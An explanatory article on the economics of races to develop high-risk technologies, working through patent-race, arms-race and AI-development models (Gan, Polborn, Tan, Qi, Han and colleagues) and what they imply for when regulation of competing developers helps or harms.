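# Regulating races to develop high-risk technologies

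## What makes a technology race different from ordinary competition?

A technology race is a competition in which the first to reach a goal gets much more than those who arrive later. Companies race for patents and new markets, scientists race for discoveries, and governments race for weapons. Many of these races do no harm, and some bring useful inventions sooner. A race becomes a concern for regulators when the technology is dangerous and making it safe takes time, because a developer that does this work may lose to one that skips it. Economists have built models of technology races since the late 1970s. Since the 2010s, some models have included the risk of a disaster that hasty development makes more likely, and much of this newer work concerns artificial intelligence (AI).

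A technology race differs from ordinary competition in how much the reward depends on finishing first. In a town with three bakeries, the second-best bakery still sells bread. A bakery that opens a month before the others earns an extra month of sales, but after that its income depends mostly on its bread. In a pure race, only the first to finish is rewarded. According to *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018), the classic economic models assume that the first firm to innovate receives a patent of some value and every other firm receives nothing. A firm that finishes one day late therefore earns nothing and still has to pay for its research.

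Most real industries lie somewhere between the bakeries and the patent. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models when a race needs regulating. It places a competition on this scale by comparing what a developer earns at each step with the final prize divided by the number of steps. If the final prize per step is far larger, speed matters most. If the steps themselves pay well, a slower developer can live on that income.

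The first-mover advantage is the extra reward for arriving first. Patent law deliberately creates one by giving an inventor the sole right to exploit an invention for a number of years. In science the reward is credit, which goes mainly to whoever publishes a result first. Software sellers often gain from lock-in, because customers who have learned a product and stored their work in it find it hard to switch to a better one. In military races, the fear is that an enemy will use a new weapon before anyone else can answer it. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022), American experts in the late 1950s believed that the Soviet Union led in intercontinental missiles and could use the lead to blackmail the world or strike first. Governments can change some of these advantages, for example by rewriting patent law, but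 they have no such control over what a new weapon is worth to an enemy.

### Why speed can be dangerous

The safety-speed trade-off is the time or resources a developer must give up to make its technology safer. A drug company that tests a medicine for another year learns more about its side effects but starts selling it a year later. Developers can face the same choice with money and equipment. Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that an AI company uses the same chips to serve customers, build stronger models and do safety research, so using more chips for one purpose leaves fewer for the others.

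A developer that bore all the losses from its own accidents would have a strong reason to accept some delay, but developers often bear only part of them. A shared hazard is a risk of disaster that one developer creates but its rivals or the public also bear. For example, a meltdown at a nuclear power station can spread fallout over people who never bought its electricity. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any one AI company destroys what all of them stood to gain. With three equal companies, each bears a third of the loss that its own haste makes more likely, and its rivals bear the rest. Gan's calculation leaves out losses to everyone outside the industry, so in reality a company can ignore an even larger share of the damage.

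In these models, "hazard" also means the rate at which disaster strikes, given that it has not struck yet. Hazard accumulates, so a small monthly risk can become a large one over a long project. In Gan's example, a hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, and the probability of at least one disaster is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. Delay lowers the total hazard by giving safety research longer to work, but raises it by lengthening the time a dangerous system is in use. Slower development is safer only when the first effect is larger.

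Two terms from game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, describe how developers respond to one another. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no participant gains by changing its own choice alone. If every phone maker fits the same charging socket, for example, no single maker gains by fitting a different one. An equilibrium can be good or bad for the participants. In a social dilemma, each participant's best choice leaves all of them worse off than joint restraint would. Two hostile states may each prefer to have nuclear missiles whatever the other does, even though both would be safer if neither had built any.

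### The economics of patent races

The first formal models of technology races dealt with money and speed, not disasters. *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) traces them to two works. Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) started from a debate in economics over whether governments should break up monopolies. Economists in the tradition of Adam Smith favour competition, while those in the tradition of Joseph Schumpeter hold that large firms with market power may innovate more. Dasgupta and Stiglitz's *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (1980) compares how fast firms do research, how many laboratories work in parallel and how much risk firms take.

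In the basic model, each firm decides how much to invest. When its research succeeds is partly random, but more investment shortens the expected wait. The first firm to succeed gets the patent. If each firm's chance of success at any given moment stays constant over time, a firm's probability of winning is its rate of success divided by the sum of all the firms' rates.

Suppose two patient firms compete for a patent worth 100, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of their combined spending. If both spend 25, each has an even chance of winning and an expected profit of 25. Neither can do better by changing its own spending, so this is an equilibrium. If both agree to spend only 5, the odds are still even and each firm's expected profit rises to 45. But a firm that breaks the agreement and spends 17 can expect a profit of about 60, while its rival's drops to about 18. Each firm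 therefore has a reason to break the agreement, and without some way to enforce it, both end up back at 25. This social dilemma arises even though the technology in the example is perfectly safe.

More rivals increase the waste. With ten firms in the same example, total spending in equilibrium rises from 50 to 90, nearly the whole value of the patent. Spending also depends on whether firms act in turn or all at once. *Optimal Sequential Contests* finds that when contestants commit their spending one after another, and each sees what the earlier ones have spent, five to ten of them are enough to use up almost the entire prize, whereas it takes a very large number when they all choose at once.

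None of this proves that the race is too fast for the public. If research speeds up in proportion to spending, the agreement to spend 5 instead of 25 makes the invention take five times as long. The wait does not hurt the firms in the example, but it would do great harm to patients who need a new drug. Dasgupta and Stiglitz found that competition in research raises innovation, *possibly* beyond what is best for society, while competition in selling existing products lowers innovation compared with monopoly. Racing and ordinary competition can therefore have opposite effects on research, so a regulator cannot treat a race as just a more intense form of ordinary competition.

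Dasgupta and Stiglitz also warned that a market may do its research too fast and take too few risks. By "risks" they meant bets on uncertain lines of research that might bring large returns, not dangers to the public. A recent result in the same tradition concerns only speed. In the patent race that *Distributional Competition* (2026) analyses, competing firms are at least as likely to have made the breakthrough by any given date as they would be if a planner set one research plan for all of them.

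In the earliest models, a firm chose its investment once, whereas real competitors watch each other and adjust. Fudenberg and co-authors introduced patent races with several stages in 1983, as *Racing to Ruin* (2026) notes, and Harris and Vickers developed models of this kind in 1985 and 1987. *On the Trail of Lost Pennies* (2022) describes the 1987 model, which Harris and Vickers called a tug-of-war. It can be pictured as a marker on a row of squares, with one firm's goal at each end. Both firms spend money every turn, and the marker moves towards the goal of whichever firm makes its discovery first. How much a firm spends depends on the marker's position.

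This branch of the literature describes three kinds of behaviour. A leader may invest early to put the prize out of a rival's reach, which economists call preemption. A laggard may leapfrog, or overtake, the leader, or it may see little hope of winning and cut its spending. The speed of a race therefore depends on the distance between the racers as well as the size of the prize. A change in what the racers know about each other can also alter that speed, even if the prize stays the same.

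### Adding a disaster

In patent-race models, haste can waste money or steer research towards the wrong projects, but it cannot cause a catastrophe. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) say their work in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* differs from these models because it treats research as creating a danger common to all the firms. Armstrong and colleagues had already connected racing with safety in 2016, showing how the value of arriving first can weaken a developer's reasons to be careful. In their model each developer decides only once, while later models let developers change course during the race.

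In Fudenberg and Koh's version, two firms each choose, at every moment, a speed between zero (a pause) and one (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or how well public institutions have prepared, rises at its own steady rate. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once it moves above, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits, and the danger grows or stays the same as the gap widens. A pause does not remove the danger immediately, because the existing system remains above the threshold until the threshold catches up.

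In a patent race, a faster rival threatens only a firm's chance of winning the prize. In a race to develop a high-risk technology, the rival's work and the firm's own work also threaten the firm's survival. Even a purely selfish developer therefore has a reason to hold back, but whether that reason is strong enough depends on how large the danger and the reward are.

Gan distinguishes three reasons why a company might still hurry: it wants its money sooner, it bears only part of the danger that its speed adds, and it wants to beat the others to the prize. Only the third is specific to races, since a bakery also likes to be paid sooner and a factory that pollutes a river also leaves part of the damage to others. The contest for the prize also explains why a common rule, a limit that binds every participant at once, differs from one company's decision to slow down. If all the companies in Gan's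 model slow down equally, each keeps the same chance of the prize, just as both firms in the patent example kept even odds when they cut their spending together.

These models show what follows from their assumptions, not how dangerous any real technology is. Han and colleagues turned to theory because data on the AI race were hard to get, and Gan calls the numbers in his baseline case a scenario, not an estimate.

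### Can belief in a race create one?

Some writers doubt that the races people talk about exist, and fear that the talk itself does damage. They draw on the Thomas theorem, a sociological idea named after William and Dorothy Thomas and taken from their 1928 book: if people believe that a situation is real, their belief has real consequences. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) gives the example of a bank run, in which customers who think that a bank is about to fail rush to withdraw their money and so cause it to fail, even if its finances were sound. The journal version of Han and colleagues' model, *To Regulate or Not*, applies the theorem to AI. A company or government that believes it is in a race will speed up, and its rivals will see this and speed up too, creating a race even if there was none before. *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals* adds that some developers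 may feel obliged to cut corners on safety to "win".

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) is an influential statement of the worry. It treats the story of a race and an actual race as separate sources of risk. The dangers it names include cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. Policy writers took up the theme. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Washington think tank CNAS, starts from Vladimir Putin's 2017 claim that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. It reports that this view had become common in national capitals, and argues that the story of an arms race brings new risks of its own. Holland Michel (2023), writing for the London think tank Chatham House, also found that assumptions about AI and national power had become entrenched in policy.

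The best evidence that a false belief can drive a sprint comes from nuclear history. American experts who feared that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles pushed for a crash programme to catch up. A 1961 US intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at four intercontinental missiles, against about forty American ones. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that the programme was unnecessary as a deterrent and hastened the arrival of weapons that leave a president only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. The atomic bomb is a harder case. Many of the scientists who worked on it feared a German bomb, but Hitler had decided against a crash programme in June 1942. The same article accepts that the American scientists were right to go ahead given what they knew. Their false belief was reasonable because they had no good information about what Germany was doing.

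The reply to the sceptics is that some rewards for coming first are real, however people describe them. A patent office would grant a patent to one applicant and refuse the next even if nobody had ever used the word "race". Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh partly conceded this, since they thought the rhetoric reflected actual changes in strategy, such as companies competing for a small pool of talented researchers. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, sees two AI races under way, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, with neither meaningfully regulated.

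A developer can be wrong about its rivals, as the Americans were about Soviet missiles, or about the value of winning. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) argues that speed is not necessarily good for people, even on selfish grounds, just because they call themselves racers and are plainly going fast. If a technology is likely to ruin whoever builds it, building it first is no advantage. Better information may correct either mistake, but it will not slow developers who understand both their rivals and the value of winning and still gain by hurrying. The Thomas theorem is therefore a good reason to check claims about a race before acting on them, but it does not show that races would disappear if people stopped talking about them.

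### What a regulator has to decide

A regulator, meaning any body that can set binding rules for developers, must decide whether to intervene in a race at all. Some races only bring a useful invention sooner, and rules that slow them down delay a benefit to the public. In a model by Han and colleagues, regulation helps under some conditions and does harm under others.

Regulators also have to choose what to act on. A rule can limit speed, require safety work, make the prize smaller or force developers to reveal their progress, and each of these acts on a different cause. An inspection that reveals a rival's true position would have helped in the missile case, but it would do little in a patent race where competitors already know each other's positions. This choice matters now for AI, where the heads of several leading companies said in September 2026 that they favoured slower development.

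Governments also have to decide when to regulate. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench ineffective rules, but waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed to serious harm. A race makes waiting riskier because developers keep advancing while the regulator gathers evidence, and a rule that takes effect after someone has won can't change how developers behaved during the race.

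## Why would a developer take a risk that could destroy its own winnings?

Imagine two firms racing for a prize worth 100, where a disaster at either firm leaves both with nothing. Each firm can develop safely or unsafely, and unsafe development is faster. If both are safe, each wins half the time and expects 50. If only one is unsafe, it wins 80 percent of the time but creates a 10 percent chance of disaster. It therefore expects 90 percent of 80, or 72, while its safe rival expects 90 percent of 20, or 18. If both are unsafe, neither gains a lead, and the chance of avoiding disaster is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. Each then expects 81 percent of 50, or 40.5.

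| A firm's expected winnings | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is safe | 50 | 18 |
| Firm is unsafe | 72 | 40.5 |

Unsafe development is the better choice in both columns. A firm with a safe rival gets 72 instead of 50, and a firm with an unsafe rival gets 40.5 instead of 18. Both firms therefore choose it, and each ends up with 40.5 instead of the 50 it would get if both developed safely. Neither gains a lead, and both run a 19 percent risk of losing everything.

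Only a very large danger changes the choice. Let p be the probability of disaster that each unsafe firm adds. Against a safe rival, a firm expects 80(1 − p) if it is unsafe and 50 if it is safe, so being unsafe is better if p is below 37.5 percent. Against an unsafe rival, it expects 50(1 − p)² if it is unsafe and 20(1 − p) if it is safe, so being unsafe is better if p is below 60 percent.

Below 37.5 percent, unsafe development is a firm's better choice whatever its rival does. With p at 37 percent, both firms still choose it, although together they face a 60 percent chance of disaster and each expects only about 20. Between 37.5 and 60 percent, there are two equilibria, one in which both firms are safe and one in which both are unsafe. With p at 50 percent, a firm that expects its rival to be safe does better by being safe too (50 against 40), but a firm that expects its rival to be unsafe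 does slightly better by being unsafe (12.5 against 10). Reliable information about the rival could keep both firms safe in this range. It would not help below 37.5 percent, because a firm would cut corners even if it knew its rival was safe. Above 60 percent, safe development is the better choice whatever the rival does.

These numbers are illustrative, and the ranges depend heavily on how much haste improves a firm's odds of winning. If an unsafe firm beat a safe one only 60 percent of the time, unsafe development would be the better choice regardless of what the rival did only when p was below about 17 percent. The size of the prize makes no difference in this game, because doubling it doubles every figure in the table.

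### Three reasons to hurry, and how much each one adds

Gan's model quantifies the three reasons to hurry: developers want to be paid sooner (discounting), the hazard falls on others, and developers are competing for the prize. Three companies pass through a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. It always spends 5 percent on safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. More capable models are more dangerous, but a slower company has more safety knowledge when it reaches each level of capability.

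In the baseline case, racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe along the way. A common rule that maximised the companies' joint expected payoff would cut the research share to 0.06 percent, lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 6 percent. The companies could still finish with so small a share because the model assumes that computing power doubles every six months. The calculation leaves out the public's gains and losses, so the timing that is best for the companies may not be best for the public. If the common rule could delay completion by at most a year, the chance of catastrophe would be 47 percent.

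To explain the gap, Gan asks how much safer one more month of delay must make the industry before a company will accept it.

The first reason is that developers discount future winnings. A month's wait lowers the expected payoff by 0.25 percent, so companies acting together would accept the delay if it removed at least 0.25 percent of hazard.

The second reason is that companies ignore the danger to others. Each of the three companies counts only its own third of the danger, so it will wait a month only if the delay removes three times as much hazard, or 0.75 percent.

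The third reason is the contest for the prize. In the baseline, each month's head start raises a company's odds against each rival by about 8 percent, and a full year's multiplies them by 2.5. The prize makes up half of the companies' potential gains, so falling a month behind reduces a company's expected payoff by another 2.5 percent. Because the company still counts only a third of the safety benefit, this loss raises the cut in hazard needed to justify waiting by 7.5 percentage points. Altogether, a racing company waits only if the month removes about 8.3 percent of hazard, 33 times what the common rule requires.

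| Reasons to hurry | Hazard a month's delay must remove | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting only (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |
| Discounting and hazard on others | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Discounting and contest | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| All three (race) | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |

How much of the risk the contest explains depends on which cause the calculation removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which closes over 90 percent of the gap between the race and the common rule. If the companies first start to count all the hazard they create, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39 percent of the original gap. The average over the two orders is 65 percent. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A company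 that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much weight to every advantage of speed, including a better chance at the prize.

The 75 percent risk is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, taken from a worked example. When Gan repeats the calculation with a 25 percent risk, removing the contest first closes 69 percent of the gap, and the contest's average share over both orders of removal falls to 44 percent. The risk to others then explains more of the gap than the contest does.

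A more serious reason to doubt that the contest dominates is that Gan did not measure how much an early finish improves a company's odds. The model assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on research, and Gan chose the strength of the contest to produce that result. Discounting and the hazard on others supplied only 0.75 percentage points of the required 8.3, so the contest had to supply the rest. Gan acknowledges that this assumption largely determines the contest's share of the gap between the two thresholds.

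The same speed could have another cause, such as companies believing that the danger is smaller, so speed alone does not show that they are chasing a prize. If the risk at full speed were about 12 percent, discounting and the hazard that falls on others would be enough to produce the assumed speed without any contest. In surveys cited by Gan, AI researchers' median risk estimates are 5 to 10 percent, although the surveys did not ask specifically about a takeoff at full speed.

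The result also depends on the assumptions that each company picks one research share for the whole period, so it cannot speed up when a rival pulls ahead, and that it earns nothing from customers along the way. Halving the strength of the contest lowers the risk from 75 to 49 percent. The direction of the result is more robust than its size. When Gan varied the inputs one at a time and refitted the contest, removing the contest first still closed between 69 and 96 percent of the gap.

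Better safety research does not remove the incentive to hurry. In the model, if each month of safety research produced 25 percent more knowledge, companies that kept their original speed would see the risk drop from 75 to 63 percent. But they respond by raising their research share from 50 to 61 percent, which brings the risk back to 66 percent.

### When caution protects nobody

In the two-firm game, the firms could lose only the prize in a disaster. A real catastrophe could cost them far more, which should make them more careful. Suppose each unsafe firm adds a 10 percent risk, as before, but a disaster also destroys an existing business at each firm. If each business is worth more than 250, each firm does best by being safe, whatever the other does.

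This protection can fail when one firm's caution does not reduce the danger. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), each player decides how tightly to restrict a new technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful and its owner more likely to win. But if any player loosens them beyond a limit that nobody knows, all the players are destroyed.

The overall risk therefore depends only on the most reckless player. A more careful player lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer, so in equilibrium all players loosen their restrictions to the same level. The player who values winning most determines which levels can last, because that player has the most to gain from loosening its restrictions a little further. The others match that player's level even if they value winning much less.

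In one of Polborn's examples, two players compete, and a catastrophe would harm each of them ten times as much as winning would benefit them. If a technology that is 10 percent more powerful wins about 57 percent of the time, the players accept a disaster risk of about 7 percent. If the same advantage wins about 95 percent of the time, they accept a risk of about 42 percent. A lone developer in this model would take no risk, because it would win anyway.

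Those figures describe the safest equilibrium. Complete recklessness by every player is also an equilibrium, because no player gains by being the only careful one. When a small advantage in power is decisive enough, complete recklessness becomes the only equilibrium, however little the players value winning. Two players are the worst case in this model, whereas in Gan's model each company races harder when there are more companies.

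Polborn introduces the problem with the atomic bomb. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk a chain reaction that could end mankind. He later agreed to go ahead if the calculated chance of destroying the earth was below about three in a million, and it came out slightly lower. Polborn considers such precision a fantasy, because the real danger was that the physicists had chosen the wrong model. An early hydrogen bomb later exploded with two and a half times the force its designers had calculated. Still, the project stopped to check the danger during a war, and players who cared only about winning would have had no reason to do that.

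Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, goes further and argues that the size of the disaster can have no effect on the decision. Suppose a technology is worth 100 to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other side. Deploying it costs 10, and there is a 50 percent chance that it fails and costs each side 1,000. The side that deploys first expects to lose 460. But if it waits and its rival deploys, it faces the same risk with no chance of the prize and expects to lose 500. Deploying is better by 40, and the difference would be the same if the disaster cost each side a million. Players deploy despite expecting a loss across a range of values that Tan calls the "suicide region", which widens as the possible disaster gets worse.

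In Tan's account, nuclear deterrence is different because a state that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the stronger its reason to wait.

The argument depends on what each side expects to happen if it holds back. Tan assumes that the rival will deploy at once, with the same chance of failure. The comparison leaves out the case where neither side deploys, which would give both zero instead of a large expected loss. It also assumes that one side's delay does not allow more time for safety research. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race has begun and mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from a disaster exceeds the first-mover advantage. Tan's result therefore applies best to a developer convinced that its rivals will not stop, and it gives that developer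 no reason to find out whether they would.

A developer that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has a further reason to hurry. If, in the same example, one side believes its technology has a 60 percent chance of working safely and its rival's has a 50 percent chance, the advantage of deploying first rises from 40 to 150. A worse potential disaster then strengthens the case for racing, because the side that considers itself safer wants even more to keep its rival from going first. Both sides can believe they are the safer one, although at most one can be right. Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who have presented their own companies as safer or more responsible than the alternatives.

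### Releasing a product too early

Competition can also shorten the last stage of development, when a product works but would benefit from more testing. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models two firms whose products become better and safer the longer the firms work on them. The firm that releases first gets the larger share of the market.

If both developers planned to release on the date a lone developer would choose, either could raise its market share from 50 to 70 percent by releasing a moment earlier. Its rival could then do the same by releasing earlier still. The planned date keeps getting earlier until 70 percent of the market with a poor product is worth no more than 30 percent with a good one. In Qi's example, which has no fixed unit of time, the race leads to a release at 0.38, when the product has reached about 32 percent of its potential quality by the example's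 formula. A lone developer would wait until 2.40, when the product has reached about 91 percent, and the best date for society is 2.64.

A larger first-mover advantage leads firms to release earlier. The same equation gives a release date of about 0.72 if the first firm gets 60 percent of the market and about 0.08 if it gets 90 percent. In this example, competition is almost the entire reason why firms release earlier than is best for society. A lone developer waits nearly long enough even though it ignores the harm its product may do to the public, because a better product also earns it more.

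That conclusion rests on the assumption that more development always makes a product safer. That assumption fits a product whose faults can be found and removed through testing, but not one that becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable, as in Gan's model. Qi's paper is also a preprint, marked as preliminary and incomplete. Qi predicts that rivals will release at almost the same time, and cites November 2025, when xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released leading models within two weeks. But companies using similar chips and methods might finish at about the same time without racing. Qi's equation also implies that once one firm has released at 0.38, the other does better to wait until 2.40.

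*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) reaches a similar result about first-mover advantage with a different model. Two firms can each release a product immediately or test it privately first. A firm that releases an unsafe product pays for part of the harm and can then withdraw it. If a firm releases a safe product before its rival, it keeps more than half the market after the rival enters.

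Suppose a safe product earns 1 per period for a firm that has the market to itself, an unsafe one costs it 5, and there is a 20 percent chance that both firms' products are unsafe. Releasing immediately loses 0.2 on average in the first period, while one period of perfect testing would reveal any danger. If both firms wait, each expects to earn 0.4 in total. If a firm that releases early would keep less than 62.5 percent of the market, both do best to wait. If it would keep more than 75 percent, both release untested products and expect only 0.3 each. Between those figures, each firm does whatever it expects the other to do. Choi and colleagues call a race in this middle range "FOMO-driven", after the fear of missing out.

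They also find that competition can make firms too slow. When private tests are poor, the best way to learn whether a technology is safe may be to release it, and each firm would rather let its rival take that risk. Both may hold back even when releasing would be better for the two of them together. For a given first-mover advantage, the firms release too early when the probability that the technology is unsafe is low. At higher probabilities too few release, and at the highest neither releases an untested product. Greater danger deters them because, unlike a player in Tan's model, a firm that waits does not suffer from its rival's accident and can even learn from it.

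## When does a race need regulating, and when does regulation make things worse?

Regulation isn't always justified when competition pushes developers into unsafe work. If skipping a safety check adds little danger and brings a useful technology much sooner, enforcing the check is over-regulation, because the lost benefit exceeds the harm prevented. If the danger is very great, developers may be careful without any rule. Han and colleagues built their model to find the range between these cases. They published it as a preprint in 2019 and in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2020. They wrote about AI, but the model's equations aren't specific to it.

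### How the model works

Two developers race to complete W steps. At each step they share an income b from the products they have made so far. The first to complete all W steps wins a prize B, which they split if they finish together.

At each step a developer works either safely or unsafely. Safe work costs c and moves at speed 1. Unsafe work avoids that cost and moves at a higher speed, s. If s is 1.5, an unsafe developer finishes a 100-step race when its safe rival has completed about 67 steps. The faster developer also gets the larger share of the income at each step, 60 percent in this case.

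A developer that works unsafely risks a setback, in which it loses everything it has earned, including the prize. The probability of a setback is p_r if the developer is unsafe throughout and half that if it is unsafe half the time. At each step, someone may also discover the unsafe work, with probability p_fo. The developer then loses its income for that step but stays in the race and can still win the prize.

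Each developer follows one of three strategies: it always acts safely, always acts unsafely, or acts as a copier, starting safely and then doing whatever its rival did at the previous step.

The developers imitate each other rather than working out their best strategy, as in evolutionary game theory, which biologists devised in the 1970s to study contests between animals. In a population of 100 developers, one developer compares its average payoff per step with another's and switches to the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βD)), where D is how much more the other developer earns and β is how strongly developers respond to such differences. With β at 0.1, a developer switches half the time if the two earn the same, and 88 percent of the time if the other earns 20 more. Occasionally a developer also tries a strategy at random, so a strategy that has died out can return. The model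 predicts the share of time that the population spends on each strategy in the long run.

### Two thresholds for a short race

In a short race, the prize per step is far larger than the income per step. One of Han and colleagues' standard examples has a prize of 10,000, a length of 100 steps, a step income of 4 and a safety cost of 1. The prize is then worth 100 per step, so the income and the safety cost hardly matter. With s at 1.5, and leaving out those small amounts, the payoffs are:

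| A developer's average payoff per step | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 50 | 0 |
| Developer is unsafe | 150 × (1 − p_r) | 75 × (1 − p_r) |

Two safe developers finish together after 100 rounds and get half the prize each, or 50 per round. An unsafe developer finishes in only about 67 rounds, so it gets 150 per round if it beats a safe rival to the whole prize and 75 if it splits the prize with an unsafe one. A higher risk of a setback lowers both of these figures. A safe developer with an unsafe rival always finishes second and gets no prize.

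The lower threshold marks the point at which developers are better off if all of them are safe. Two safe developers each earn B/2W per step, while two unsafe ones each earn (1 − p_r)sB/2W. Safety therefore pays better for both when (1 − p_r)s is less than 1, which means

p_r > 1 − 1/s.

For s = 1.5, the threshold is 0.33, because speed multiplies the payoff by 1.5 and a setback risk of one third cancels that gain.

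The upper threshold marks the point at which safe behaviour spreads. Suppose that half the developers are safe and half are unsafe, so that each meets both kinds of rival equally often. The safe strategy does better if its payoffs against the two kinds of rival add up to more than the unsafe strategy's. Game theorists call a strategy that passes this test risk-dominant. In a large population of imitators, it is also the strategy with the better chance of taking over from the other when it starts with a single developer. Safety is risk-dominant when

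B/2W + 0 > (1 − p_r)(sB/W + sB/2W).

Multiplying both sides by 2W/B gives 1 > 3s(1 − p_r), or

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

For s = 1.5, this threshold is 0.78. The 3 appears because an unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half of it against an unsafe one, while a safe developer wins half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. Copiers do not change the result, because a copier that meets an unsafe rival falls behind at the first step, never catches up and, like a safe developer, wins none of the prize.

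### Three zones

The two thresholds divide short races into what Han and colleagues call the innovation, dilemma and compliance zones. The table gives an example of each for s = 1.5.

| Zone | Example of p_r | Payoff if all are safe | Payoff if all are unsafe | Behaviour that spreads | Enforcing safety is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation (below 0.33) | 0.2 | 50 | 60 | Unsafe | Harmful |
| Dilemma (0.33 to 0.78) | 0.6 | 50 | 30 | Unsafe | Beneficial |
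| Compliance (above 0.78) | 0.9 | 50 | 7.5 | Safe | Redundant |

In the dilemma zone, everyone would be better off if all developers acted safely, but competition favours unsafe development. In the example, a rule that made both developers act safely would raise their payoffs from 30 to 50 in this zone, but lower them from 60 to 50 in the innovation zone. Unsafe behaviour spreads in both zones, so a regulator cannot tell from that behaviour alone which zone a race is in.

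In the part of the dilemma zone where the risk is below 0.67, a developer gains by being unsafe even if its rival is safe, so enforcement would have to last as long as the race. Between 0.67 and 0.78, a developer with a safe rival does better to stay safe, but unsafe behaviour still spreads because a safe developer loses so much whenever it meets an unsafe one. In this range, a regulator that got all developers to be safe at the same time could then relax enforcement a little, since no single developer would gain by becoming unsafe again.

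Regulation may still be useful in the zone labelled "redundant". Even at a risk of 0.9, a safe developer surrounded by unsafe ones earns almost nothing, while each of its rivals can expect about 7.5 per step. An industry that starts out unsafe becomes safe only when chance and imitation produce enough safe developers. That eventually happens in a simulated population of 100, but it may take too long in an industry of three companies. Han and colleagues accept that encouraging safe behaviour could be useful in this zone if developers have not yet learned what serves them best.

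### Why long races are different

In a long race, the income along the way outweighs the prize. If the race in the example had a million steps instead of 100, the prize would be worth 0.01 per step, against an income of 4. Unsafe developers would then gain very little from finishing early. Two unsafe developers share the same income per step as two safe ones, and being unsafe saves them only the cost of safety.

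Without detection, two safe developers earn 1 each per step (half the income of 4, minus the safety cost of 1), and two unsafe ones earn 2 × (1 − p_r) each. Two unsafe developers therefore earn more than two safe ones until the setback risk reaches 0.5. In general, this threshold is 2c/b and does not depend on speed. It is high here because Han and colleagues set the safety cost at half of what a developer would otherwise earn. If safety cost only a tenth of those earnings, the threshold would be 0.1.

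Detection matters much more in a long race because developers depend on the income it takes away. In a short race, a developer that loses a step's income can still win the prize, so the chance of detection appears in neither of the short-race thresholds. These results stay the same in an extension where a developer that is caught also loses its income for many later steps. In a long race, this longer punishment has the same effect as certain detection at every step.

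Strong detection can make developers too careful by the model's standard. Suppose the setback risk is 0.2 and the chance of detection is 0.5. If all developers are unsafe, each earns 1.2 per step, compared with 1 if all are safe. But when an unsafe developer competes with a safe one, the unsafe developer earns 0.96 and the safe one earns 1.8, because the safe one collects the whole income whenever its rival is caught. Safe behaviour therefore spreads, and each developer ends up earning 1 instead of 1.2. If detection stopped altogether, unsafe behaviour would take over and each would earn 1.6. Han and colleagues conclude that in such conditions a regulator should encourage risk-taking, for example by monitoring less.

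Two features of the model weaken this conclusion. The first is the high cost of safety, since avoiding that cost is the only benefit of being unsafe in a long race. The second is that the preprint's payoff table gives a copier with an unsafe rival no risk of a setback, although the copier is itself unsafe at every step after the first and should face almost the full risk. Without detection, copiers therefore outcompete unsafe developers at any risk above 0.25, even though all-unsafe development gives a higher payoff up to 0.5. The range between 0.25 and 0.5 is one of those in which Han and colleagues recommend encouraging risk. If copiers bore the risk they took, they would prevail only above 0.5 and this conflict would disappear. The example with detection does not depend on copiers, because developers that are always safe also beat unsafe ones there.

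Three members of the team later explained the model to a general audience in The Conversation, calling short races "sprints" and long ones "marathons". They advised regulators to give priority to sprints and warned that a single rule for every race would work poorly. This is a reasonable guide to where trouble is likely, but their equations do not support regulating every sprint, since one with a setback risk of 0.2 and a speed gain of 1.5 lies in the innovation zone.

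### More racers and shared setbacks

Adding racers leaves the lower threshold of a short race where it was. With N developers, each gets one Nth of the prize whether all are safe or all are unsafe, so N cancels out. The upper threshold rises to

p_r > 1 − 1/(N × H × s),

where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/N. For two developers, N × H is 3, as before. For s = 1.5, the upper threshold is 0.88 with three developers and 0.94 with five. The dilemma zone then covers almost every risk above one third, because the more developers there are, the likelier it is that at least one is unsafe and takes the prize from the rest.

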